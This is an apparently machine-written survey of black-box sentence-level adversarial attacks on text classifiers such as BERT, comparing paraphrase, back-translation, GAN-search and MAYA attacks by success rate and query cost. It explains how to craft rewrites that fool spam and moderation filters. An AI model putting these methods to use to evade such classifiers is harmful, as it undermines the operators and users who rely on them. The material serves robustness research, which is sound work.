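# Sentence-level attacks on text classifiers that use the classifier's output probabilities

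## What the attacker can see and what counts as a successful attack

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes. People use classifiers to filter spam, moderate comments, sort news by topic and find out whether customers liked a product. Most text classifiers in current use are neural networks, which compute a probability for each class. The probabilities sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the predicted label. For the film review "The plot is thin, but the acting makes it worth seeing," a classifier with two classes, positive and negative, might return 0.97 for positive and 0.03 for negative, so the predicted label is positive.

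An adversarial example is an altered version of a positive text that a person would still read as positive but that the classifier labels negative. Spammers can use these examples, and researchers look for them to find a classifier's weak points before others do. The operator decides how much of the classifier's output outsiders can see, so it matters how much easier adversarial examples are to find when the probabilities are visible. Most published experiments on this question test attacks on classifiers built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or on its close relatives.

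### Black-box access and the three kinds of reply

An attacker with white-box access has the classifier's parameters and can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to any small change in the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send texts to the classifier and observe what it returns. *Exploiting Class Probabilities for Black-box Sentence-level Attacks* (Moraffah and Liu, 2024) distinguishes three black-box settings by what the classifier returns.

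In a blind attack, the attacker gets no reply from the classifier, or doesn't use it, and produces rewrites in the hope that some of them work. With label feedback, the attacker sees only the predicted class, and the literature calls attacks that use it decision-based or hard-label. With probability feedback, which some commercial services provide, the attacker sees a probability for each class, and the attacks are usually called score-based or soft-label.

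*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image classifiers, describes an intermediate case in which a service returns scores for only the few most likely classes. With a two-class sentiment classifier, the attacker loses no information under this restriction, since one probability determines the other.

The same image experiments gave an early measurement of how much harder an attack becomes without any probabilities. Ilyas and colleagues tried to make a classifier assign a randomly chosen wrong class to photographs while changing each pixel only slightly. With all probabilities visible, they succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top label visible, they succeeded on 90% of 100 images, and the median rose to 2.7 million queries, about 230 times as many. Much of the increase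 comes from having to estimate the missing probability. The label-only attack submits many copies of the current image, each with faint random noise added, and uses the share that receive the desired label as a stand-in for the probability. Sentences have no obvious equivalent of faint noise, so the factor of 230 should not be applied to text.

Queries cost money, and Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that a long run of nearly identical texts also raises the risk that the operator notices. Researchers therefore set a query budget. *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) defines it as the maximum number of queries per input, after which the attack counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues allow 50, 100 or 150 queries for one-sentence film reviews of about 20 words, and 400, 700 or 1,000 for long reviews of about 215 words.

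An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many queries it was allowed. Guo and colleagues ran TextFooler, a widely used attack that relies on the classifier's output probabilities, against a BERT classifier on the short film reviews. It succeeded on 13.7% of the reviews when limited to 50 queries and on 73.2% when limited to 150.

### Swapping words and rewriting sentences

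TextFooler is a word-level attack. It deletes each word of the text in turn and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. It then replaces the most influential words with synonyms, one at a time, until the label changes.

A sentence-level attack rewrites the whole sentence or its structure. The review above could become "What makes it worth seeing, thin plot or not, is the acting." An attacker can produce such rewrites with a paraphrase model, which is a neural network trained to restate sentences, or with back-translation. In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) used back-translation to attack Bangla sentiment classifiers, translating each text into English and back. As Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, edits to single words largely rule out paraphrase and changes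 of style, so a sentence-level attack can reach texts that a word-level attack cannot.

### What a probability tells the attacker

To use the probabilities, an attacker has to turn them into one number that says how far a candidate, a rewritten text that could go to the classifier, still is from being misclassified. The common choice is the margin loss, which Moraffah and Liu take from work by Carlini and Wagner in 2017. Write $p_i(x')$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $i$ for the candidate $x'$, and $y$ for the correct class. Then

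$$L(x') = \max\Big\{0,\ \log p_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} \log p_i(x')\Big\}$$

The loss is the log-probability of the correct class minus that of the most probable incorrect class, with negative values set to zero. It falls as the two probabilities get closer and reaches zero when they are equal. Once the incorrect class is more probable, the candidate is misclassified and the loss stays at zero, so the attacker gains nothing by raising that class's probability further.

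Suppose the attacker has two rewrites of the film review, and the classifier gives the first a probability of 0.93 for positive and the second 0.55. With natural logarithms, the original's loss is $\log 0.97 - \log 0.03 \approx 3.48$, and the rewrites' losses are about 2.59 and 0.20.

| Text | Probability of positive | Predicted label | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.97 | positive | 3.48 |
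| First rewrite | 0.93 | positive | 2.59 |
| Second rewrite | 0.55 | positive | 0.20 |

All three texts get the same label. An attacker who sees only labels learns that both rewrites failed and has no reason to prefer either. With probability feedback, the attacker can also see that the second rewrite came close to changing the label, while the first barely changed the probabilities.

With more than two classes, the margin carries information that the correct class's probability alone does not. For example, a news classifier with four topics might give the correct one a probability of 0.40. If the strongest of the other three has 0.35, the margin loss is 0.13, and a small change to the text may be enough to flip the prediction. If the other three have 0.20 each, the loss is 0.69, although the correct topic's probability is the same.

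### Why sentences are hard to search

Knowing that one rewrite is better than another helps the attacker only if they can use it to decide what to try next. This is easy with images because each pixel is a number that the attacker can raise or lower by as little as they like. Ilyas and colleagues add a pattern of random noise to the image, subtract the same pattern from the original, and compare the two resulting probabilities. They repeat this with many patterns, then average the patterns, weighting each by its effect on the probability. They use this average as an estimate of the gradient, which they never see, to choose how to change the image next.

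Word swaps are coarser, but the attacker can still search them systematically. A 20-word review with ten synonyms for each word has 200 neighbours that differ from it by one word. When a swap lowers the probability, the attacker knows which word was responsible and can keep that change while trying another.

Paraphrases offer neither. A paraphrase model might return 50 rewrites of the review as a discrete set, with nothing in between. They may differ in word order, vocabulary and length all at once. Probability feedback lets the attacker pick the best of the 50, but no defined step leads from that rewrite to a better one, because the attacker can't tie the change in probability to any particular feature of the sentence. Moraffah and Liu describe the relationships between such candidates as undefined, and give this as a reason why earlier sentence-level attacks mostly used only labels or no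 feedback.

One solution is to search a continuous numerical representation of the data instead of searching among sentences, as Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) did in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*. The numbers can be changed by small amounts, as an image can, and a generator produces text from them. Moraffah and Liu's method, the S2B2-Attack, adds feedback from the classifier's output probabilities to this type of search. The term "search space" covers both the set of candidates that an attack can produce and any way of moving from one to another.

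### What counts as success

To count as successful, an attack must do more than change the classifier's label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) defines a successful adversarial example as an altered text that achieves the attacker's goal, such as a wrong label, and satisfies a list of pass-or-fail constraints. According to *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong et al., 2020), a good adversarial text must fool the classifier, stay similar to the original, read fluently, and keep the original's true label.

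The last requirement, label preservation, rarely matters with images, because faint noise does not make a panda look like a gibbon to a person. In text, changing one word can change the correct label. Xu and colleagues note that without this requirement, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, since the attack could replace "amazing" with "awful". The classifier's new label would be correct, so the attack would not have exposed a weakness.

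Preserving a text's meaning does not always preserve its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

The attack success rate is the share of texts the classifier originally classifies correctly for which the attack finds at least one misclassified rewrite that passes its validity checks. Roth and colleagues generate 48 paraphrases of each original and count a success if any one of them is valid and misclassified. More attempts per text therefore raise the rate even if the rewrites get no better. Ahmed and colleagues also track falls in confidence that leave the label unchanged, and treat a fall to near-chance confidence as a partial success, though the stricter definition above counts it as a failure.

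Since nobody can read every candidate during a search, attacks use automatic stand-ins for the validity checks. For meaning, the most common one is sentence-embedding similarity. A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, its embedding, and sentences with similar meanings should end up with embeddings that point in similar directions. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$ the similarity is the cosine of the angle between them,

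$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when they point the same way. The Universal Sentence Encoder, often shortened to USE, is the usual choice in this literature. Its scores have a correlation of 0.782 with human ratings on a standard benchmark of sentence pairs, according to Morris and colleagues. That is useful but well short of reliable for a single pair. Xu and colleagues found that one attack which produced incoherent sentences still sometimes got good similarity scores.

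Fluency checks mostly rest on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})\Big)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after the words before it. (In practice models work with word fragments, but the idea is the same.) If the model gives every word a probability of one in a hundred, the perplexity is 100. Lower values mean more predictable text. Guo and colleagues and Moraffah and Liu both compute it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On short film reviews with 50 queries, the average perplexity of the adversarial texts in Guo and colleagues' comparison of label-only attacks ran from 209 to 428, so some attacks left much stranger prose than others. Perplexity has nothing to say about the true label, however.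 "This film is awful" is perfectly fluent.

Xu and colleagues hold that only people can judge whether a text has kept its label, so they leave label preservation out of their automatic measures. Roth and colleagues use a contradiction-detection model as a proxy, and reject any rewrite that the model gives a probability of 0.2 or more of contradicting the original. They also require an embedding similarity of at least 0.8 between the rewrite and the original, and a passing score from a model trained to detect whether a sentence is acceptable English.

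### How loose checks inflate success rates

The thresholds in these checks can determine the result. Morris and colleagues showed this in 2020 for two well-known word-level attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which were both supposed to preserve meaning. They asked people whether the changes to each text had preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. TextFooler's checks had accepted a change in the description of a film from "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

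"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" kept TextFooler's search but tightened its checks. Swapped words now needed a similarity of at least 0.9, whole sentences needed 0.98, and a grammar checker rejected new errors. People now agreed, on average, that the altered film reviews kept their meaning (4.18 out of 5). The attack's success rate against a BERT classifier fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on those reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp reviews.

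Most of the fall in attack success came from the check on individual words. When Morris and colleagues removed only that check, success on film reviews rose back to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% when they removed only the sentence-embedding check. A paraphrase has no pairs of swapped words to compare, so sentence-level attacks cannot use the word check and have to rely on the sentence embedding. A threshold of 0.98, fitted to texts with a few swapped words, probably does not suit a sentence with a new structure. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would resist paraphrases that strictly preserve meaning.

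They also found that TextFooler had reported higher success rates than GeneticAttack because its checks were looser, not because its search method was better. When both searches used the same checks, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often, with 95.0% against 91.1% under TextFooler's loose checks and 12.0% against 10.6% under the strict ones. It also needed more than 40 times as many queries. Claims that probability feedback beats label feedback need the same caution, because two attacks that differ in feedback often differ in their checks too. For example, Moraffah and Liu's definition of the success rate sets no minimum similarity, so their success rate has to be read together with the average similarity, which they report separately.

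The problem persists in Guo and colleagues' experiments. With 50 queries per short film review, the label-only attacks in their comparison all succeeded on 90.7% of the texts against BERT, while TextFooler, which used the probabilities, succeeded on only 13.7%, as mentioned earlier. TextFooler spends its first queries testing each word, whereas the label-only attacks start by replacing words at random until the label flips. Even after repair, the label-only attacks had changed 14% to 31% of the words, against 11% for TextFooler, so their higher success rate does not show that labels are more informative than probabilities. The attacks they also tried on a GPT-4o mini model succeeded on 71.7% of the reviews and changed 20% to 33% of the words.

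Guo and colleagues then used GPT-4o to check the labels. It gave the correct sentiment for 91.5% of the original film reviews but for only 61% to 66% of the adversarial texts made against BERT. Ten human volunteers, who read texts made with a budget of 100 queries, did little better, at 63% to 70%, which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't simply fooled by the same changes as the victim classifier. If about a third of the "successful" rewrites no longer carry their original label, a success rate of 90.7% drops to roughly 60%. Labels survived more often in longer texts. On Yelp reviews, which average about 150 words, GPT-4o still gave 92% to 95% of the adversarial texts their original label, perhaps because reviewers state their verdict more than once in a long review.

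## Paraphrase attacks that use no feedback or only labels

To judge what output probabilities add to a sentence-level attack, researchers need to compare it with attacks that don't use them. Moraffah and Liu compare their method with three older ones, among others. Two of these, SCPN and SynPG, are paraphrase models that an attacker can use without any feedback from the classifier. The third is based on generative adversarial networks and searches for rewrites using only the predicted label. A translation-based method from 2018 also relies on labels.

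### SCPN: rewriting a sentence to fit a template

Back-translation often changes a few words of a sentence but keeps its structure. A syntactically controlled paraphrase network (SCPN) lets the user choose the structure. *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes the structure with a parse tree, which divides a sentence into phrases and those phrases into smaller ones. "She drove home" divides into a noun phrase ("She") and a verb phrase ("drove home"). A template keeps only the top two levels of the tree, which here are the sentence and, below it, the noun phrase followed by the verb phrase.

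The training data came from ParaNMT-50M, a collection of more than 50 million English paraphrase pairs. Its makers machine-translated the Czech side of a Czech-English corpus into English and paired each translation with the matching English sentence from the corpus. Iyyer and colleagues parsed these pairs, then trained SCPN to produce one sentence of a pair from the other sentence and the target sentence's parse.

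The full parse of a paraphrase isn't available before the paraphrase is written, so the attacker supplies a template. A second network expands the template into a full parse, using the original sentence's parse as a guide, and SCPN generates a sentence to fit. When SCPN received only the template, it tended to lose the meaning and often produced short, formulaic sentences. A filter then discards outputs that share too few words with the original or whose embeddings are too far from it.

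Iyyer and colleagues randomly drew ten of the twenty most common templates and tested the resulting paraphrases on sentiment classification of film-review sentences and on entailment, where a classifier predicts whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Both classifiers were LSTMs, a type of neural network that was standard before BERT. An example counted as broken if the classifier got the original right and at least one paraphrase wrong. For comparison, they also tested the ten most probable outputs of a back-translation system.

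| Attack | Task | Examples broken | Adversarial texts that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN | Sentiment | 41.8% | 77.1% |
| Back-translation | Sentiment | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| SCPN | Entailment | 33.8% | 77.7% |
| Back-translation | Entailment | 20.4% | 81.0% |

The last column comes from crowd workers, who labeled 100 adversarial texts from each attack. If those samples are representative, SCPN found a label-preserving adversarial rewrite for roughly 32% of the sentiment examples, and back-translation for about 14%. One of SCPN's successes turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure." The words are nearly the same, so the classifier's error must come almost entirely from their new order.

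The attack is blind because it writes its paraphrases without using the classifier's replies, but an attacker who can't check the results may do much worse than the success rate suggests. A rate of 41.8% could mean that only one of the ten paraphrases of each broken sentence fools the classifier, or that all ten do. A spammer who can send only one message, and can't test it first, would succeed about 4% of the time in the first case and 41.8% in the second.

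### SynPG: learning structure from single sentences

SCPN needs millions of paraphrase pairs, which are scarce in many languages and specialised fields. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, instead trained a model called SynPG on about 21 million single sentences from ParaNMT-50M, without their paraphrases.

SynPG splits each training sentence into its words, with their order removed, and its parse, with the words removed. One encoder processes the words and another the parse, and a decoder learns to put the sentence back together. For a sentence $x$ of $n$ words, with unordered words $\bar{x}$ and parse $p_x$, training minimises

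$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid \bar{x}, p_x, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is low when the model gives a high probability to each correct next word. To get a paraphrase, the user keeps the words and supplies a different parse. During training, Huang and Chang also hid each input word with a probability of 0.4, so that the model would learn to supply words the original does not contain.

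Removing the word order stops the model from copying its input. When Huang and Chang trained a similar model on intact sentences, it copied the original instead of following the requested parse. Its outputs matched the target template for 33.5% of test sentences, compared with 33.6% for copying every sentence unchanged and 71.0% for SynPG.

SynPG's input leaves out word order, which carries some of a sentence's meaning. "The film is not dull, it is clever" and "The film is not clever, it is dull" contain the same words and have the same parse, so SynPG receives identical inputs for both. Huang and Chang acknowledge the general problem but argue that a decoder trained on enough text can usually infer a sensible order. That works when only one order is plausible, as with "the dog chased the ball", but both sentences about the film are plausible, and they have opposite labels.

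Both research teams asked crowd workers to rate 100 filtered paraphrases per system on the same three-point scale.

| System | Grammatical paraphrase | Ungrammatical paraphrase | Not a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCPN with templates | 62.3% | 19.3% | 18.3% |
| Back-translation in the SCPN study | 65.0% | 17.3% | 17.7% |
| SynPG | 44.3% | 32.0% | 23.7% |
| Back-translation in the SynPG study | 63.6% | 22.4% | 14.0% |

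The studies used different raters, filters and translation systems, but their back-translation scores are close enough to suggest that SynPG's paraphrases are worse than SCPN's. Even after filtering, about one in five of SCPN's outputs and one in four of SynPG's were not paraphrases. Some templates don't suit the sentence. For example, SCPN turned a statement that someone seems "to be an excellent burglar when the time comes" into the question "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?"

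Huang and Chang used SynPG to defend classifiers, not to attack them, so they reported no attack success rate for it to compare with SCPN's. When they attacked sentiment classifiers with five SCPN paraphrases per sentence, the prediction changed for 46.7% of the examples. Adding SynPG's paraphrases to the training data lowered this figure to 39.6%, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences from 91.9% to 88.9%. Moraffah and Liu later included SynPG among their baselines as a blind attack.

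### Translating until the label changes

An attacker who sees labels can stop as soon as a paraphrase changes the label. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, used labels this way to find "semantically equivalent adversaries", rewrites that keep a sentence's meaning but change the model's prediction. Their method translates the sentence into Portuguese and French, collects many possible back-translations, and sends them to the classifier until the label changes or the remaining candidates are too far from the original in meaning.

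Probabilities do appear in this method, but they come from the translation models. For an original $x$ and a paraphrase $x'$, the similarity score is

$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1, \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P(x' \mid x)$ is the probability of getting $x'$ by translating $x$ out and back, and $P(x \mid x)$ is the probability of getting the original sentence back. Dividing by the second number makes scores comparable between sentences, because a sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability thinly over them. Ribeiro and colleagues used crowd workers' judgements to set the minimum score, at 0.0008. From the victim classifier, the attack takes only whether the label changed.

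They tested the method on 100 film-review sentences that a simple sentiment classifier, fastText, had labelled correctly. At least ten people rated how close each adversarial sentence was in meaning to the original, from 1 to 5, and a rewrite counted only if its median rating was 4 or more. In 300 comparisons, the automatic method succeeded 26% of the time. Crowd workers who wrote their own rewrites succeeded 25% of the time, with ten attempts each and after being told immediately whether each attempt had changed the label. SCPN's higher rate of 41.8% includes rewrites whose meaning no one had checked.

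When people chose among the method's five highest-scoring adversarial rewrites, picking the one closest in meaning to the original, success rose to 33%. All five had already changed the classifier's label, so the gain came entirely from better judgement of meaning, which probability feedback from the classifier would not have provided.

The automatic rewrites also stay very close to the original. On sentiment, they averaged 9 character edits, compared with 43 for human rewrites. A typical automatic change was "They are" to "They're", whereas one person turned "Also great directing and photography" into "Photography and directing were on point." Although the method generates whole sentences, a word-level attack could produce many of its successful rewrites.

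Ribeiro and colleagues also generalized individual successful attacks into replacement rules. One rule, changing "movie" to "film", flipped 2% of the sentiment classifier's correct predictions by itself. Sets of up to ten rules that human experts had approved flipped 10.9%, compared with 3.3% for rules the experts devised themselves. An attacker can apply such a rule to new texts without further queries, so labels collected on one set of texts can strengthen a later blind attack.

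### Searching outward from the original

The translation method can test only the sentences its translation models produce. Zhao and colleagues instead represented each sentence as a point in a continuous 100-dimensional space, called a latent space, and searched for the nearest point that corresponds to a sentence the classifier labels differently.

They built the latent space with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks, a generator and a critic, train against each other. An encoder turns real sentences into lists of 300 numbers, called codes. The generator learns to turn random points in the latent space into similar codes, while the critic learns to distinguish the generator's codes from real ones. A decoder turns codes back into sentences. An inverter network learns the generator's mapping in reverse, so the attacker can find the point that corresponds to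 a given sentence.

Write $I(x)$ for the point that the encoder and inverter assign to the sentence $x$, $G(z)$ for the sentence that the generator and decoder produce from the point $z$, and $f$ for the classifier's predicted label. The attack looks for

$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \ \text{ subject to } \ f(G(z)) \neq f(x)$$

The simpler of the two search procedures works outward from $I(x)$ in thin shells. It draws 100 random points at distances between 0 and 0.01, decodes each into a sentence and gets the classifier's label for it. If every label matches the original's, the procedure draws 100 new points at distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. Once a shell contains sentences with a different label, it returns the one whose point is closest to $I(x)$.

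The faster procedure starts with a wide range of distances and narrows it. Suppose it first samples distances up to 1, and the nearest sampled point with a changed label is at 0.6. The next batch covers distances from 0 to 0.6. If no label changes there, the procedure samples only the outer half, from 0.3 to 0.6. If that batch contains a changed label at 0.45, the range becomes 0 to 0.45. Once the range is narrower than 0.01, the procedure checks a few thin shells just inside the nearest changed-label point found so far. Zhao and colleagues report that this was about four times faster and gave similar results.

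They tried the attack on entailment classifiers, rewriting one sentence of each pair, and trained the GAN on sentences of at most ten words. The search had to go further to fool more accurate classifiers. The average distance was 0.12 for a classifier with 62% accuracy, 0.14 for an LSTM with 70%, and 0.26 for a TreeLSTM (an LSTM that follows the parse tree) with 89%.

The outward search has no distance limit, so it continues until some label changes. The difficulty of the attack would therefore be measured better by how far the meaning drifts than by the success rate. In a pilot study with 20 sentence pairs, people judged 81% of the rewrites against the LSTM similar to the original, but only 58% of those against the more accurate TreeLSTM. To fool the TreeLSTM, the attack changed "The man is walking his dog" to "A man is winning a race." Ribeiro and colleagues objected that closeness in the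 latent space does not guarantee equal meaning, and Zhao and colleagues themselves acknowledge the implicit assumption that small steps leave the true class unchanged. The search can also start from the wrong point, because the inverter only approximates the original sentence's position.

The search also needs many queries. Reaching a distance of 0.26 in steps of 0.01, with 100 queries per step, takes about 2,600 queries. A fourfold reduction would still leave about 650 for a sentence of ten words or fewer, while Guo and colleagues allow at most 150 for 20-word film reviews.

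### What the failed attempts could have told the attacker

None of these methods measures how close a failed rewrite came to changing the label. In the earlier film-review example, they would treat the rewrites with probabilities of 0.93 and 0.55 for positive as equal failures. SCPN's attacker would move on to the next template, even though the one that produced 0.55 might succeed with a slightly different full parse. Iyyer and colleagues suggested that a signal from the attacked model could guide the choice of template. The translation method would discard the 0.55 rewrite, which could have been the starting sentence for another round of translation.

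The GAN search loses the most by not using probabilities, because each failed point lies in a known direction from the original as well as at a known distance. After a point produces 0.55, a sensible next step is to go further in the same direction. The search instead draws new random directions, which in a 100-dimensional space are usually almost at right angles to any particular direction worth following. With probabilities, an attacker could estimate a good direction from the sampled points, as Ilyas and colleagues did for images.

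The GAN search also wastes some of its label feedback. After finding a point with a changed label, it uses that point's distance from the original as its new limit but goes back to sampling in every direction. It could instead test points on the line between the two, which requires only labels. A probability-guided attack may therefore outperform this method partly because its search procedure is better.

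A continuous search space cannot explain such a lead either. Zhao and colleagues describe their GAN's space as "dense and continuous", and their search depends on the distance between any two of its points. Moraffah and Liu class this space as discrete, together with those of paraphrase models, but that description fits a list of back-translations better. The GAN's decoded sentences are discrete, but so are those of any attack that produces text. Zhao and colleagues even proposed replacing the GAN with a variational autoencoder, the type of model that Moraffah and Liu later used for the S2B2-Attack.

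## MAYA: choosing the rewrite that lowers confidence most

An attacker who sees probabilities can keep a failed rewrite that came close to changing the label and rewrite it again. *Multi-granularity Textual Adversarial Attack with Behavior Cloning* (Chen, Su and Wei, 2021) describes MAYA, an attack that does this. MAYA changes the text at several scales, from single words to the whole sentence. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to imitate MAYA's choices with fewer queries, and adapted that model to classifiers that return only labels.

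### The search loop

MAYA first parses the sentence into constituents, the nested phrases and clauses of its parse tree. It sends the whole sentence and every constituent longer than one word to three paraphrasing systems: Baidu's translation service for back-translation, a style-transfer model, and a paraphrase model built on Google's T5 language model. Each paraphrase then replaces the original constituent, and the rest of the sentence stays the same.

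A phrase rewritten in isolation may not fit its surroundings, so MAYA applies two filters. It first rejects any candidate in which LanguageTool, a grammar checker, finds more mistakes than in the original. From the remaining paraphrases of a constituent, it keeps the one whose sentence embedding is closest to the original's. MAYA sets no minimum similarity, so it keeps the closest paraphrase even when all of them are poor.

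MAYA also makes a second group of candidates by replacing each word in turn with a blank. It then sends both groups to the classifier. If any paraphrases change the label, MAYA returns the one closest in meaning to the original. If none do, it looks for the candidate that lowered the classifier's confidence most.

If that candidate is a paraphrase, it becomes the new starting sentence. If it has a blank, a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, suggests ten words to fill it. MAYA removes antonyms of the original word and submits the completed sentences to the classifier one at a time. If none of them changes the label, MAYA compares the one that lowers confidence most with the paraphrases and chooses whichever gives the lowest confidence. MAYA also fills in the blanks this way when only sentences with blanks change the label, because an attacker needs a complete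 text.

Write $s_t$ for the sentence at the start of round $t$, $p_y$ for the probability of the correct class, and $C(s_t)$ for the paraphrases and completed sentences still available at the end of the round. The next starting sentence is

$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{c \in C(s_t)} \big[\,p_y(s_t) - p_y(c)\,\big]$$

Because $p_y(s_t)$ is the same for every candidate, this rule picks the candidate with the lowest probability for the correct class. The margin loss would give the same ranking with two classes, but it might not with more, because MAYA's rule ignores the probability of the strongest incorrect class.

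### A worked example

The classifier initially gives the film review from earlier, "The plot is thin, but the acting makes it worth seeing", a 0.97 probability of being positive. The probabilities below are invented, and the table shows only four of the first round's candidates.

| Candidate in the first round | Part changed | Probability of positive (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| The story is weak, but the acting makes it worth seeing. | First clause | 0.92 |
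| The acting makes it worth seeing, although the plot is thin. | Whole sentence | 0.88 |
| The plot is thin, but the acting means you should see it. | Verb phrase | 0.81 |
| The plot is thin, (blank) the acting makes it worth seeing. | The word "but" | 0.70 |

No rewrite has changed the label, and the one with the blank lowered confidence the most. The masked language model fills the blank with "yet", "though", "and" and seven other words. The best of these, "and", lowers confidence only to 0.85, while the rewritten verb phrase lowers it to 0.81. MAYA therefore keeps "The plot is thin, but the acting means you should see it."

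In the second round, MAYA parses and paraphrases that sentence. The classifier assigns one paraphrase of the whole sentence, "You should see it for the acting, even if the plot is thin", a 0.46 probability of being positive, so it now predicts negative and the attack ends.

Even this eleven-word review takes many queries. The first round needs eleven for the blanks, up to ten for the suggested words, and one for each paraphrase.

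### How much depends on single words

MAYA is only partly a sentence-level attack. Its word-replacement step closely resembles BERT-Attack, an earlier word-level attack that also fills blanks with a masked language model and keeps the word that lowers the classifier's confidence most. Chen and colleagues restricted MAYA to different parts of the sentence and attacked a BERT sentiment classifier with each version.

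| Parts that the attack may rewrite | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents parsed as sentences or clauses | 12.9% | 6 |
| All phrases and clauses | 51.9% | 26 |
| Single words only (BERT-Attack) | 90.4% | 81 |
| Everything | 98.8% | 71 |

Paraphrasing helps, since the full attack succeeds more often than BERT-Attack and needs slightly fewer queries. But without word replacements, the attack's success rate drops by almost half. Rewriting only sentences and clauses, which comes closest to a sentence-level attack, succeeds on about one review in eight.

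Chen and colleagues also counted which constituents MAYA selected on these reviews. About two-thirds were single words or punctuation marks, with adjectives the most common, and only 8% were sentences or clauses. The selection rule may favour words because replacing "excellent" with a blank removes the evidence for a positive label, whereas a good paraphrase keeps that evidence in another form. The blank will therefore often lower the classifier's confidence more.

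MAYA's overall success rate is therefore weak evidence of how useful probabilities are for rewriting sentences. To examine this, Moraffah and Liu later used sentence-only variants, MAYA-score and MAYA-decision.

### An agent that imitates MAYA

MAYA submits every candidate to the classifier to find the one that lowers confidence most. An attacker who could predict which one that is would need to submit only that candidate. *Learning to Attack* (Zang, Hou and colleagues, 2020) had already trained an attack to use fewer queries by learning from its past attempts. Chen and colleagues instead used behaviour cloning, training an agent to imitate MAYA.

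The agent is a BERT model with one extra layer. It reads the current sentence together with a candidate and returns a score for how promising the candidate is. For its training, Chen and colleagues built a local classifier with the same architecture as the victim classifier and let MAYA attack it. If the candidates have scores $a_1, \dots, a_k$ and MAYA chose candidate $j$, the training loss is

$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{a_i}}$$

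which is low when the agent gives MAYA's choice a much higher score than the others.

During training, the next round starts from the candidate the agent chooses, even when MAYA would have chosen another. MAYA's choice is still used as the right answer for each round, so the agent learns what to do after a bad choice. If it were trained only on MAYA's searches, it would never be trained on the sentences its own mistakes produce.

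In an attack, the agent scores all candidates without querying the victim. If the top-scoring candidate is a paraphrase, the agent submits only that text, and if the label doesn't change, it starts the next round from that paraphrase. If the top-scoring candidate has a blank, the agent tries up to ten words in the blank and keeps the one that lowers the victim's confidence most.

To check whether imitation helped, Chen and colleagues ran the same attack with an untrained agent. It succeeded on 74.2% of the film reviews against BERT with an average of 31 queries, compared with 94.4% and 18 queries for the trained agent. Training helped, but the attack usually changes the label even when candidates are poorly chosen, because it gets many attempts and still uses the victim's probabilities to choose words.

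The query counts exclude queries to the local classifier, which MAYA can make without limit. The attacker needs the data to train this classifier and some idea of the victim's architecture, though knowing the architecture turned out to matter little. An agent trained on a local BERT classifier succeeded on 94.9% of reviews against RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, compared with 95.2% for an agent trained on RoBERTa itself. Against a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads text in both directions, the BERT-trained agent succeeded on 92.9%, compared with 98.0% for an agent trained on the BiLSTM.

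### The label-only version

The agent's attack needs the victim's probabilities only to choose a word for a blank when none of the candidates changes the label. In that case, the label-only version keeps the completed sentence whose embedding is least similar to the original's, on the reasoning that a sentence further from the original is more likely to fool the classifier.

That rule works against preserving meaning. If the options for "excellent" are "superb", "decent" and "expensive", the label-only agent will probably keep "expensive" and continue from there. With access to probabilities, the agent could keep "decent" if that lowered the classifier's confidence more.

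The label-only version also depends on probabilities. It chooses candidates using scores from an agent that learned from MAYA, which made its choices using the local classifier's probabilities. The victim's operator can't prevent this by hiding the victim's probabilities.

### Success rates and query counts

Chen and colleagues tested the attacks on three datasets. SST-2 contains film-review sentences of about 21 words with positive or negative labels. MNLI contains sentence pairs for entailment, and AG's News contains short news texts of about 39 words on four topics. The number in parentheses is the average number of queries per successful attack, so it excludes queries from failed attacks.

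| Dataset and classifier | MAYA | Agent with probabilities | Agent with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BiLSTM | 98.5% (59) | 98.0% (18) | 94.2% (22) |
| SST-2, BERT | 98.8% (71) | 94.4% (18) | 94.9% (22) |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 96.6% (75) | 95.2% (20) | 92.9% (23) |
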